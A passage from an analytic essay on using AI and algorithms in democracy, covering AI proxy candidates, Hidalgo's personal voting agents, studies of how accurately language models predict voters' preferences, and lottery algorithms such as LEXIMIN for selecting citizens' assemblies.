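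A proxy should sometimes break the promise to follow the AI's advice. If VIC advised Miller to sign an illegal contract, he would have to refuse or face the consequences himself, because he would be the official who signed it. No responsible mayor could therefore keep a promise to let AI make "100% of the decisions", which is how Miller described his promise when he conceded. A more careful candidate might promise to follow the system unless its advice was illegal or dangerous, but the proxy would still have to judge what was dangerous.

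The arrangement also fits badly with the usual ideas of representation. In 1774 the politician Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgement and should not sacrifice it to their opinion. Others think representatives should do what their voters tell them. Miller offered neither, since he would have followed instructions from software instead of his own judgement. Gaitana's proxies were closer to the second idea, but they would have taken instructions from an online community that was not the same as their voters.

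An AI candidate may also give voters conflicting answers during a campaign, because a chatbot talks to each voter separately and language models may answer the same question differently from one conversation to the next. A human candidate at a public meeting gives everyone the same answer, so they can all hold her to it. If a chatbot tells a farmer that it will cut water charges and a shopkeeper that it will raise them, both may vote for it, and one will be disappointed. Its makers could prevent this by publishing fixed positions on the main issues, as parties do in their manifestos.

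### Removing a proxy

Nobody can punish VIC for a bad decision, but voters could remove Miller at the next election for following it. That is an advantage over the hypothetical referendum that handed appointments to software for twenty years.

The threat of removal is supposed to influence officials before they act, and it works best on those who want to keep their jobs. Landon Miller's campaign announced that he "doesn't care about politics", according to KGAB, so losing a council seat might not have worried him much. An organisation that wanted to win more elections, such as Victor Miller's Rational Governing Alliance, would have a stronger incentive to avoid a bad term, because a disaster in Cheyenne would make it harder to find voters elsewhere. The threat might then influence the people who maintain the AI system, much as it influences a party that has to defend a bad mayor's record.

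After voters dismiss a proxy, the same software can run again through another person. Victor Miller lost in 2024 as the proxy for the software VIC, and his nephew ran as its proxy in 2026. VIC still needed voters' approval to govern, and they refused again. They can keep refusing as long as someone tells them which candidates are proxies.

Removal from office is a better safeguard when a machine controls one office than when it controls many. A mayor who follows a chatbot still faces a council that can oppose her and reporters who can question her. But suppose 350 of the 650 members of the British House of Commons had promised to follow the same model. An update that changed the model's output on a tax bill could turn a majority for the bill into a majority against it overnight, without anyone persuading a single member. Voters could replace all 350 at the next general election, but until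 then the company that supplied the model would have more influence over the law than any party leader.

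## Software agents that vote for individual citizens

An AI mayor would have represented everyone in Cheyenne, including the people who voted against it. The physicist César Hidalgo has instead proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen would have a separate representative. In *A bold idea to replace politicians*, a 2018 TED talk, he imagines a senate with one senator for each citizen. Each senator would be a software agent that predicts how its citizen would vote, and the agents would decide on laws.

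### How augmented democracy would work

Hidalgo objects to representatives in general. Each politician represents many people and offers them a package of policies, so a voter who wants both lower taxes and looser drug laws may find no party that offers both. He also sees representatives as a weak spot, because anyone who gains control of them, or of how people choose them, controls the democracy.

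Citizens could replace representatives by voting on every law themselves, but few would have the time. In one two-year Congress, the US House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000, and over 300 became law. In *Augmented Democracy*, a set of answers to questions about the talk, Hidalgo adds that people rarely use even the chances they already have to participate. Madrid lets residents help decide how to spend about €30 million, yet only a few proposals attract more than a few dozen votes. He concludes that citizens have too little attention to give to democracy, and that better communication will not help.

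Suppose Congress is debating a tax on petrol, and a citizen called Maria has an agent. The system would work in five steps:

1. Maria gives the agent information about herself. She might answer questionnaires, take psychological tests or let it see what she reads and buys.
2. She picks an algorithm from an open marketplace, and it builds a model of her preferences from this information. She can switch to another algorithm at any time.
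3. The algorithm compares her preferences with the text of the bill and predicts whether she would support it.
4. The agent votes accordingly. Maria can leave it on autopilot or have it ask her before every vote.
5. If she thinks the agent got it wrong, she corrects it, and it uses the correction in later predictions.

This gives Maria much more control than data democracy would, because she decides what to share and can withdraw it. Hidalgo would also keep her data in a personal store rather than on one company's platform. He compares this with email, which many organisations provide and none controls. That would keep the data dispersed, but power could still become concentrated if most citizens picked the same algorithm.

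Hidalgo wants universities, libraries and charities to run unofficial trials of augmented democracy, and does not propose replacing parliaments. When he presented the idea, he said that neither the public nor the technology was ready. He also describes it as a dial that a society can turn gradually. If every agent copied the vote of its owner's member of Congress, the system would reproduce the present one. Citizens could then hand over one kind of decision at a time.

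Lechterman objects that politicians not only process preferences but also find experts, negotiate and exercise judgement, which frees everyone else for other work. Hidalgo partly answers the point about negotiation. If agents representing 30% of citizens supported a bill, 25% opposed it and 45% abstained, its drafters would have to rewrite it until it had enough support. The agents might also predict which clauses their owners dislike. But somebody would still have to think of new compromises, and Hidalgo would at first leave the writing of laws to politicians.

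### The Brazilian experiment

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, a website called Brazucracia showed volunteers pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and asked which they preferred. A volunteer might choose, for example, between investing in clean energy and expanding subsidised pharmacies. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) used these choices to test whether language models could predict people's preferences. The experiment also forms the first chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026).

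The data came from 267 people, who made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals. On average, even these volunteers judged only about 33 of the 2,211 possible pairs, or about 1.5%.

The researchers tested six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B. They randomly split the volunteers into two halves and fine-tuned (further trained) each model on the first half's choices and personal details, including age, sex, education, location and political orientation. Each model then predicted the second half's choices from their personal details alone.

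LLaMA-2 was the most accurate, with 76.7% of its predictions correct. The figure was 70.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 69% for Mistral and Falcon. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers tested the models against a "bundle rule" based on party labels, which assumes that left-wing volunteers always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models did better than the rule in 21 of 24 cases, each combining a model, a political orientation and a candidate's programme. For left-wing volunteers and Lula's proposals, every model was right at least 80% of the time, while the rule was right 71% of the time. When both proposals came from the same programme, the rule could not make a prediction, but the models were still right between 65% and 77% of the time. This supports Hidalgo's complaint that parties offer policies in packages that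 do not fit their voters very well.

The study is weaker evidence for personal agents, because the models had seen none of the previous choices of the people whose choices they predicted. Two left-wing men of 26 with master's degrees from Rio de Janeiro would have received identical predictions, even if they disagreed about pharmacies. In a further test of group preferences, the researchers also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo some of the volunteers' own choices, and its predictions helped more. An agent that knew Maria's views might therefore do better than these figures suggest. It would also face a different task, because a vote on a bill requires a yes or a no, and a person who prefers clean energy to pharmacies may support both.

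The researchers also tested whether the models could help a small sample represent all 267 volunteers. They calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its contests that it won. They then compared the sample's win rates with the whole group's using R², a statistic that is 100% for a perfect match. For a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, R² was only about 30%. It rose to about 75% when the researchers added a model's predictions for roughly 50 more people.

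Most of that improvement is possible because 13 people provide so little information. Together they make about 425 choices, so each of the 67 proposals appears in only about 13 contests, and luck has a large effect on its win rate. With a quarter of the volunteers in the sample, the models added only 7 to 10 percentage points. All the participants were volunteers from the site and leaned left as a group, so the experiment does not show what Brazilians as a whole wanted.

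Gudiño-Rosero reports that all six models predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices better than those of non-graduates. Some models also changed their answers when the two proposals swapped places. In the worst cases, they gave the same answer in both orders less than 70% of the time.

### How more accurate agents can pick the loser

A difference in agents' accuracy between groups can matter more than their overall accuracy. Suppose 52% of citizens favour policy A, 48% favour policy B, and everyone lets an agent vote for them.

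| Accuracy of the agents | Votes for A from A's supporters | Votes for A from B's supporters | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% for everyone | 39% | 12% | 51% |
| 75% for A's supporters, 80% for B's | 39% | 9.6% | 48.6% |

In the first case, a quarter of citizens have an agent that votes against their wishes, but A still wins. Wrong votes from the two sides largely cancel out, though they halve A's lead over an even split. In the second case, A loses even though the agents are right for 77.4% of citizens overall instead of 75%, because only the agents of B's supporters have improved. If agents are right for 75% of A's supporters, A loses once they are right for more than about 77% of B's supporters.

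The first case also depends on there being many agents whose mistakes are independent. In a town of 1,000 voters, A would get 510 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, and would fall short of 500 about 22% of the time. With a million voters, that would practically never happen. But if most of the agents run on one model and it misreads a clause in the bill, they will all make the same mistake, and adding more voters will not correct it.

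Uneven turnout can distort ordinary elections in a similar way. If 60% of A's supporters and 70% of B's turn out, A gets 48.1% of the vote and loses. But a citizen who stays at home knows she has not voted, while one whose agent has misjudged her may believe her vote went to A when it went to B.

How much an agent's errors matter depends on what a representative is for. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) defines digital representation as simulating a person's behaviour so that the decision procedure yields an equivalent outcome to the one they would have produced by taking part themselves. This standard is demanding when five people are drafting a joint statement, since each of them can change it. It is far too easy to meet in a national vote, where a citizen's agent could vote at random for the rest of her life and probably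 never change a result, though few people would say it had represented her.

### Tests with newer models

The models in the Brazilian experiment are several generations old. Even GPT-4 and Claude 3, which the researchers left out because they could not yet fine-tune them, are now old. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a small Llama model. They gave both models profiles of Americans who had reported voting in the 2012, 2016 or 2020 presidential election, including 5,141 people for 2020. Each profile stated the person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and the models had to predict which of the two main candidates the person had voted for.

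Individual accuracy was about 85%, but the predicted vote shares of some groups were wrong by 10 points or more. This can happen when the errors favor the same party. For example, in a group of 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans, a model that mistakes 15 Republicans for Democrats and makes no other errors is right about 85 people, but it predicts a Democratic share of 75% instead of 60%.

The 85% figure does not show how much models have improved since the Brazilian experiment. Knowing an American's ideology makes it fairly easy to guess whether she voted for Biden or Trump, and the models' training data probably included a great deal about these elections. It would be harder to guess how she would vote on a new bill on fishing rights.

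Two obvious remedies did not work. Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer removes random errors but not systematic ones, and telling the model to be fair could double its error for a group. Removing gender from the profiles cut Claude's largest error for a gender group by 42%, and removing education cut its largest error for an education group by 64%. But removing race raised the average error for racial groups by more than 40%. A citizen who tells her agent to ignore her race may therefore increase its errors about people like her.

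These results qualify a more hopeful finding by Majumdar and colleagues. Their paper *Generative AI voting* (2024) found that fair ways of combining votes could offset many of the models' biases and inconsistencies, so that collective results matched human choices better than individual votes did. Qi and colleagues accept this for random errors, but point out that errors shared by a whole group remain when votes are combined.

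Agents predict a person's answers more accurately when they are built from richer information about that person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes agents that researchers built from interviews and tested on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. People do not always repeat their own answers two weeks later, so the researchers divided each agent's accuracy by the consistency of the person it represented. On this measure the agents scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for agents that knew only demographic details. Another project built agents for 2,058 Americans from hundreds of survey answers each. These agents were right about 72% of the time, which was 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. This implies that people repeated their answers only about 82% of the time. Some of an agent's apparent error therefore comes from people changing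 their answers, and more data will not remove it.

Hidalgo promised agents that could represent a citizen who is liberal on some questions and conservative on others. Language models may be particularly bad at this. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people's attitudes to price regulation with those of their digital twins, another name for personal agents. Conservatives were less keen on regulation in both groups, but the link was stronger among the twins. An agent like this would tend to represent an unusual conservative as a typical one, leaving her with the package of policies that Hidalgo wanted to free her from.

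### Habermolt: agents that deliberate

Some researchers have built agents that discuss as well as vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent first interviews its user and keeps notes on her views in a text file. At intervals she sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its notes good enough. It writes an opinion on her behalf, can propose a statement for the whole group to adopt, and ranks all the proposed statements. A voting rule that compares the statements in pairs then picks the winner.

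The system saves the user time because she need not know that any of this is happening. She can edit the notes, the opinion or the ranking whenever she likes, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows her one of her agent's actions, usually the one most likely to have misrepresented her.

When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions. They found that opinions the agents wrote by themselves resembled one another more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic. On a scale where 1 means nearly identical, the average similarity was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one. The size of this gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Longer notes about the user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.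 Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions partly reflected the models' default view of the topic. *LLM Voting* (2024), an earlier study of citizens' budgets, also found that language models' votes were less diverse than human votes.

The winning statements tended to be vague. For example, a statement might say that the city should improve public transport, which every agent can accept, without proposing something a council could act on, such as 20 more buses paid for by higher parking charges. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement. The site's own method produced the most representative statements, and a single model told to be specific produced the most practical ones. The judges were also language models, which guessed from each user's notes which statement suited her better, so the comparison does not show how the users themselves would have judged the statements.

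The finding that matters most for Hidalgo is that few users corrected their agents' opinions, which is the last of his five steps. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. It seems more likely that many of the other 83 never looked than that they were all satisfied, since people use such agents to avoid spending time on politics. When a user did correct her agent, the change usually affected its later opinions but not the ones it had already submitted in other discussions. An agent active in many discussions could therefore leave many mistakes for its owner to find.

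Errors need not be accidental either, because, as Gudiño-Rosero warns, manipulated input can skew such systems.

### Ford's case for regulating agents

The computer scientist Bryan Ford (2018), in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, thinks that a ban on voting agents cannot work, even if these faults seem to justify one. Many voters already use voting advice applications, websites that ask for a person's opinions and show which parties match them. Ford cites a 2012 survey in which 20% to 40% of the electorate in several European countries had used one. Many more people form their opinions from news feeds arranged by an algorithm. A state could stop voters from following such advice only by taking away their privacy and their freedom to choose.

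Ford therefore compares delegation to algorithms with drug abuse and prostitution. He argues that even people who consider such delegation a vice may do better to bring it into the open and regulate it tightly than to ban or ignore it. He suggests letting voters use advice tools inside an official electronic voting system, provided that the makers publish their code so anyone can look for errors or hidden bias, and that the system publishes how many people use each tool.

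If the figures on use showed that one agent had cast 30% of the votes on the petrol tax, researchers would know to examine that agent first. Ford worries elsewhere in the paper about "accidental dictators", people who gain enormous power because many voters delegate to them. A professor came close to becoming one in the German Pirate Party's internal trials. The maker of a popular agent could gain power in the same way, and without published figures nobody would notice.

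Publishing the agent's code would achieve less than it might have in 2018, because language models are hard to interpret even when their code is public. Testing the agent on thousands of sample bills would reveal more about how it would vote.

The argument that prohibition is impossible also applies better to advice than to voting. If a citizen has to mark a paper ballot alone in a booth, software can advise her but cannot vote for her. A ban on agents casting votes would therefore be practical in a country with paper ballots, but much less so in one with online voting, where she could give the agent her password. Paper ballots also protect secrecy. Hidalgo wants only Maria to be able to see what her agent decided, but if she can see the record, she can also show it to someone who has paid for her vote.

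### Agents with old opinions

Even an accurate and well-regulated agent might freeze its owner's preferences before debate could change them, as the computer in Asimov's "Franchise" did. If Maria tells her agent in January that she wants a new tram line, and the estimated cost has doubled by October, the agent may vote for a project she no longer supports. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts preferences from demographic details, as the Brazilian models did, because debate can change Maria's mind without changing her age, sex or education.

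Hidalgo raises the possibility of giving preferences an expiry date. This would help with the tram, but short expiry periods would bring back the work that agents are supposed to save. If Maria had to renew 50 preferences every month, she would answer 600 questions a year, whereas Congress passes only about 150 laws.

On the deliberative view, citizens must debate with one another even if their agents are kept up to date. Lechterman thinks Hidalgo's proposal neglects this. Hidalgo replies that his proposal could lead to more debate. For example, a newspaper might publish how the agents would vote on gun control, and its readers could argue about the result. This is a good answer for the unofficial trials he recommends, because nothing has been decided yet. If the agents' votes were binding, readers would be debating the issue after it had been decided.

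A compulsory delay might preserve some of the benefit. The agents could hold a provisional vote, and citizens would then have a month to discuss it and instruct their agents again. But this relies on people checking what their agents have done, which few of Habermolt's users did. Low and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with their own site. The agents do most of the deliberating while their users are away, so the users miss the exchange that might have changed their minds. A user may still be persuaded by reading the winning statement, but if she then edits her agent's opinion, her edit does not show whether she has changed her mind or is correcting a mistake.

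### From policies to people

Hidalgo's agents would vote on bills. Some people thought he was proposing software that votes for politicians, which he calls "very far from the idea". Extending his system to elections would still be easy, and language models can already recommend a party.

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) tested such recommendations on 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. The researchers told Google's Gemini 3 Flash where each person stood on taxes, immigration and climate change, and how much each issue mattered to them, then asked it to name a party. For a slim majority, Gemini chose a party closer to their views on these issues than the one they had voted for. It chose a more distant party for just over 10%. The benefit was greatest for people with little formal education or interest in politics, which is encouraging because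 these people use voting advice websites least.

The mistakes again favored some parties over others. Atkinson and Saproza compared Gemini with a standard formula that uses experts' ratings of the parties to measure how far each one is from a voter. The two agreed in just under 70% of cases. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two smaller parties. If millions of agents used Gemini to vote, these parties could gain or lose seats for reasons nobody could trace.

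Atkinson and Saproza also stress that voters have good reasons besides these three issues for choosing a party. Germans cast one vote for a party and one for a local candidate, and the study used only the party vote because the candidate vote might depend on things like the candidate's quality. But a candidate's quality is often what citizens most need to judge when they choose an official.

Even a complete record of Maria's views on trams and petrol may not help her agent choose the city auditor from the first section, because the three candidates may hardly differ on policy. She wants to know who will read the invoices carefully and stand up to the mayor. The agent could predict that she would choose her own party's candidate, which amounts to the bundle rule. Or it could compare the candidates' records and pick the best candidate. In the second case, its vote would reflect the software's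 assessment of merit more than Maria's preferences, and the same model might cast the same vote for neighbours who disagree with her about everything else.

The argument from limited attention is also weaker for elections. Most people can find an hour every four years to compare three candidates, even if they don't have time to read 300 laws. The argument would be stronger if the city also elected 40 members of minor boards, whom few voters have heard of. But an agent might have little information about them either, and a mistake would be harder to undo, because an unsuitable official may stay for a full term, while a legislature can repeal a bad law the following month.

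Personal agents have one clear advantage over the other ways of letting software fill offices. Unlike the majority in the imaginary referendum, Maria gives away only her own vote, and she can take it back before the next election. If every resident has freely chosen an agent and can overrule it, then citizens have authorised the votes that put B in the auditor's office. Premise 7, that citizens have not authorised those votes or cannot do so, would then be hard to defend, unless authorisation requires people to make each choice themselves.

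This advantage disappears if the city assigns agents to people who have not asked for them. Majumdar and colleagues consider using AI to represent citizens who abstain. An agent for every absent resident would raise turnout to 100%, but none of those residents would have authorised the vote cast in their name. Some would probably be glad of the help, but others may have stayed at home because they disliked all three candidates.

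## Lotteries and algorithms that select citizens' assemblies

Personal voting agents are still mostly experiments, but algorithms already select members of citizens' assemblies. These assemblies bring together a few dozen to a few hundred ordinary people, who spend several days studying a policy question and then make recommendations. Organisers choose members by lot, a method called sortition, and many use software for the final draw.

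These assemblies can help change a country's constitution. Ireland's had banned abortion since 1983, and Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* reports that even fairly progressive politicians avoided the subject for fear of losing votes. An assembly took it up, and in 2018 voters removed the ban in a referendum. Governments do not always have to follow an assembly's advice. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains that in Ireland a parliamentary committee reviews it first.

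### From invitation to panel

Organisers usually fill an assembly in four steps:

1. They send invitations to thousands of random residents.
2. The people who accept form a pool of volunteers. They tell the organisers their age, sex, education, region and sometimes their political views.
3. The organisers set quotas, which are upper and lower limits on the number of members from each group. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.
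4. A selection algorithm draws a panel of the right size that meets every quota.

The first step can need its own algorithm. German municipalities hold the population registers, so organisers have to pick towns before they can pick people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) uses data from the national assembly on nutrition to compare ways of picking towns without involving too many of them.

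Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) report in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* that usually 2% to 5% of people who are invited accept. Graduates accept more often than other people, so the pool contains too many of them, and the quotas are meant to correct this.

Correcting for an unrepresentative pool of volunteers makes their chances of selection unequal. Suppose that eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for a panel of four. In a simple lottery, each would have a 40% chance. But half the adults in the area have no degree, so the organisers require two graduates and two non-graduates. Each graduate then has a 25% chance, and both non-graduates are certain of a seat.

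Whether this looks unfair to the graduates depends on whether one compares everyone invited or only those who volunteered. Suppose the organisers had invited 100 graduates and 100 non-graduates. Eight graduates would have accepted and two of them would have got seats. Two non-graduates would have accepted and both would have got seats, so 2% of the people invited from each group would have joined the panel. To give the two groups equal shares of the panel, the quota gave graduates who volunteered a 25% chance of a seat and non-graduates who volunteered a 100% chance.

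### How crossing quotas shut people out

Some inequality is therefore unavoidable, but older software produced much more of it than the quotas required. It filled the seats one at a time, drawing at random from people whose selection seemed unlikely to break a quota later. Computer scientists call such methods greedy because they take the best next step without planning ahead. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that these methods do not guarantee volunteers any minimum chance of selection.

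Adding age to the pool of ten shows how this happens. Seven of the eight graduates are over 40 and one is younger. One of the two non-graduates is over 40 and the other is younger. The organisers want a panel of two people, with one graduate and one non-graduate, and one person from each age group.

A greedy method might begin with the two non-graduates, because they are scarce, and toss a coin between them. If the older one wins, he or she takes the seat for someone over 40, and only the younger graduate can join. If the younger one wins, the seven older graduates compete for a single seat, so each has a 1/2 × 1/7 chance of selection, or about 7%.

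Real assemblies have more categories, typically four to eight. A volunteer whose traits are all common can easily fail to be selected, because people with scarcer traits may already have filled the quota for one of hers.

### LEXIMIN

Flanigan and colleagues designed LEXIMIN, a method that computes a lottery over complete panels before drawing anyone. It makes the lowest chance of being selected among the volunteers as high as possible. If several lotteries tie, it picks the one with the highest second-lowest chance, and so on.

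Only eight panels drawn from the pool of ten meet the quotas. Seven of them pair an older graduate with the younger non-graduate, and one pairs the younger graduate with the older non-graduate. LEXIMIN gives each panel a one-in-eight chance of being selected.

| Volunteer | Chance under the greedy method | Chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven older graduates | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| The younger graduate | 50% | 12.5% |
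| The older non-graduate | 50% | 12.5% |
| The younger non-graduate | 50% | 87.5% |

No lottery could give everyone more than a 12.5% chance of being selected. If one of the seven panels with an older graduate became more likely, another panel would become less likely, and somebody on that panel would fall below 12.5%.

There are about 10²⁹ ways to pick 20 people from a pool of 250, far too many to list even after the quotas rule out many of them. But there is always a fairest lottery that uses only a small number of panels, and LEXIMIN builds up that set gradually. It starts with a few permitted panels and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for the permitted panel that would most improve the lottery, adds it and recalculates. When no other panel would improve the lottery, LEXIMIN draws a panel at random, using the probabilities it has calculated.

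### What LEXIMIN changed

Flanigan and colleagues tested LEXIMIN on data from ten real assemblies in Europe and North America. They compared it with LEGACY, the greedy program that the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser, had used before. Five of the assemblies show the range of results.

| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Smallest chance, LEGACY | Smallest chance, LEXIMIN |
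|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | at most 0.17% | 4.0% |
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| of by for* | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In the assembly run by of by for*, an American organiser, the lowest chance any volunteer had of being selected was at most 3 in 10,000 under LEGACY and nearly 1 in 20 under LEXIMIN. In the typical assembly, LEGACY gave almost half the volunteers a smaller chance than LEXIMIN gave anyone. LEGACY did reasonably well only for MASS LBP, whose quotas ruled out relatively few panels.

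LEXIMIN was bound to produce the highest minimum chance of selection, because it maximises that minimum. It also lowered the Gini coefficient, a general measure of inequality, by 5 to 16 percentage points in nine of the ten assemblies and hardly changed it in the tenth.

Flanigan and colleagues show that even if people with common traits volunteer more often, this cannot make up for their smaller chance of a seat under LEGACY. In the typical assembly, the unluckiest volunteer's chance was less than a hundredth of the average. To make up for this, such people would have to accept invitations more than 100 times as often as the average person. That is impossible if the average rate is 2%, because their rate would have to exceed 200%.

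By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had selected more than 40 panels with LEXIMIN. Organisers in the United States, Denmark, Germany and Belgium had also used it. Anyone can run it on the website Panelot.

### Lies, diversity and dropouts

LEXIMIN raises the smallest chances without limiting the largest, which can reward lying. If one of the older graduates in the pool of ten claims to be a young non-graduate, his chance rises from 12.5% to about 43%. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), volunteers who can guess which traits are scarce may be able to raise their chances to 100%. The opposite rule, Minimax, keeps the largest chance as small as possible but sets no lower limit on the smallest. In the pool of ten, it would allow a lottery that gave one older graduate a 50% chance and the other six no chance.

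A lottery that gives everyone an equal chance can also prevent some people from ever serving together. Suppose that four people, A, B, C and D, volunteer for two seats and there are no quotas. One lottery tosses a coin between the pairs AB and CD. Another makes all six pairs equally likely. Everyone has a 50% chance in both, but in the first lottery A and C can never serve together. If A and C are the only tenants in the pool, the first lottery will always select exactly one tenant, even though no quota requires it.

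LEXIMIN measures fairness only by each person's chance of selection, so it does not distinguish between these lotteries, and in practice it uses few panels. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents an alternative, MAXENTROPY, which makes every permitted panel equally likely. One way to do this is to draw panels at random from the full pool until one meets the quotas. That could take far too long with a real pool, so the program uses a faster method that gives the same result.

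De Azevedo and Gölz tried MAXENTROPY on 86 real lotteries, and it produced a panel in 78 of them within a 20-minute limit. Its panels contained more combinations of traits than LEXIMIN's. They also ran the programs with one quota missing, such as the one for age, to see how often the panels would meet it by chance. In many cases, none of the panels LEXIMIN used would have met it. This is a serious fault, because the members of any assembly have traits that nobody thought to set a quota for.

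However, MAXENTROPY is less fair to individuals. Across the 47 lotteries that all the methods could handle, the smallest chance any individual had of being selected averaged 8.0% under LEXIMIN, 3.4% under MAXENTROPY and 2.1% under LEGACY. A combined version is designed to match LEXIMIN's chances while spreading them over as many panels as possible. It kept almost all of MAXENTROPY's diversity, but it is slow. With LEXIMIN's chances as its target, it finished on only 48 of the 86 lotteries.

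A balanced panel can become unrepresentative if members drop out before the first meeting. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, studied 25 American and Canadian assemblies and found that young people, racial minorities, people without stable housing and those with the least education dropped out most often. Organisers choose alternates to fill the gaps, but must do so before they know who will be missing. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's risk of dropping out, simulate many sets of absences, and pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas. In their tests, this gave better representation with fewer alternates than the usual methods.

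Their method does not try to give volunteers similar chances, though, and often guarantees that particular people are selected. In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) let organisers set a minimum and maximum chance of selection for every volunteer, then look for a panel that will stay close to its quotas if members drop out. Their approach also accounts for members dropping out together, as they might in a snowstorm. Setting the two limits closer together tends to move the final panel further from its quotas.

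Since 2019, two Belgian regional parliaments have set up permanent bodies of citizens chosen by lot. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) gives methods for drawing a series of panels for such bodies, so that each panel is representative and everyone has the same chance of serving over the whole series.

### What people still decide

These programs select members using only chance and the traits in the quotas, without rating who would make a good member. They therefore have much less influence over the result than software that ranks candidates by merit. But people still make several choices that shape the result.

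Organisers choose the quotas. If an assembly on housing has quotas for age and region but not for renting or owning, it may end up with hardly any tenants. Organisers also decide what to do when quotas conflict. The Center for Climate Assemblies once set exact targets that no panel could meet all at once, so it ranked them by importance. Deciding whether to put the quota for young people ahead of the quota for non-graduates is a political judgement, even if it looks technical.

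The organisers also choose the fairness measure. Panelot's designers plan to offer MAXENTROPY as an option, so an organiser could pick a method that raises one volunteer's chance of selection and lowers another's. Publishing the choice before people volunteer would prevent an organiser from trying several methods and keeping the one that favours a friend.

Whoever commissions the assembly sets its remit. If a government asks how to recycle more packaging, the members may never get to discuss banning it. *From Clicks to Consensus* adds that policymakers often receive only recommendations that more than 75% of members support. Under that rule, a proposal with 74% support would not reach them.

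The public can check by hand whether a finished panel meets its quotas, but cannot tell from the panel whether everybody had a fair chance of being chosen. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped the organisers turn LEXIMIN's lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered from 000 to 999. Lottery machines then drew the three digits of the winning panel's number in a live broadcast. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels included them, and someone on 47 panels had a 4.7% chance of being chosen.

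Viewers could see from the machines that nobody had rigged the final draw, but not whether anyone had tampered with the list of panels. Someone could have left a volunteer off most of the panels before the broadcast began. An outsider could check only by running the published program on the same pool, which would require personal details that the organisers may not be free to share.

### Must everyone else defer?

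Even a properly run lottery leaves out nearly everyone. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political theorist Cristina Lafont argues that assemblies should not make binding decisions, because other citizens would have to defer to them blindly. Suppose that a country is evenly split on a carbon tax, and so are the 100 members of its assembly when they first meet. After four weekends of evidence and argument, the members vote 70 to 30 in favour, but the country is still evenly split. If the government introduces the tax, it is asking citizens to accept a decision because people like them changed their minds.

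But a citizen who stayed at home does not know whether she would have joined the 70 or the 30. The members resembled her in age and education when they arrived, but they have since heard arguments she has not. She can vote for a party whose programme she agrees with and vote against it next time, but she has no such control over the assembly. The Belgian philosopher Vincent de Coorebyter, quoted in *Grandjean* (2020), complains that selection by lot hands sovereignty to an assembly "selected without us".

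Lafont thinks assemblies should inform and challenge public debate, so that citizens outside them can hear the reasons and make up their own minds. The Irish abortion assembly fits this role well because voters made the final decision. Her objection is much stronger against an assembly that makes laws by itself.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, would give such bodies more power. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argues that elections exclude people too, since candidates need money, confidence and connections that most citizens lack. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of governing. She also thinks that a varied group is often better at solving problems than a group of very able people who think alike. In her view, people outside the assembly need not defer to it blindly, because it should work in public and they should be able to put proposals on its agenda and force a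 referendum on its laws. The people as a whole could also vote to set up the system.

These safeguards answer much of Lafont's objection, but they take away some of the assembly's power. If citizens often force referendums, the assembly mainly advises them, and if they rarely do, most of them still live under decisions they have not examined. Landemore can fairly reply that this is also true of the laws that elected parliaments pass.

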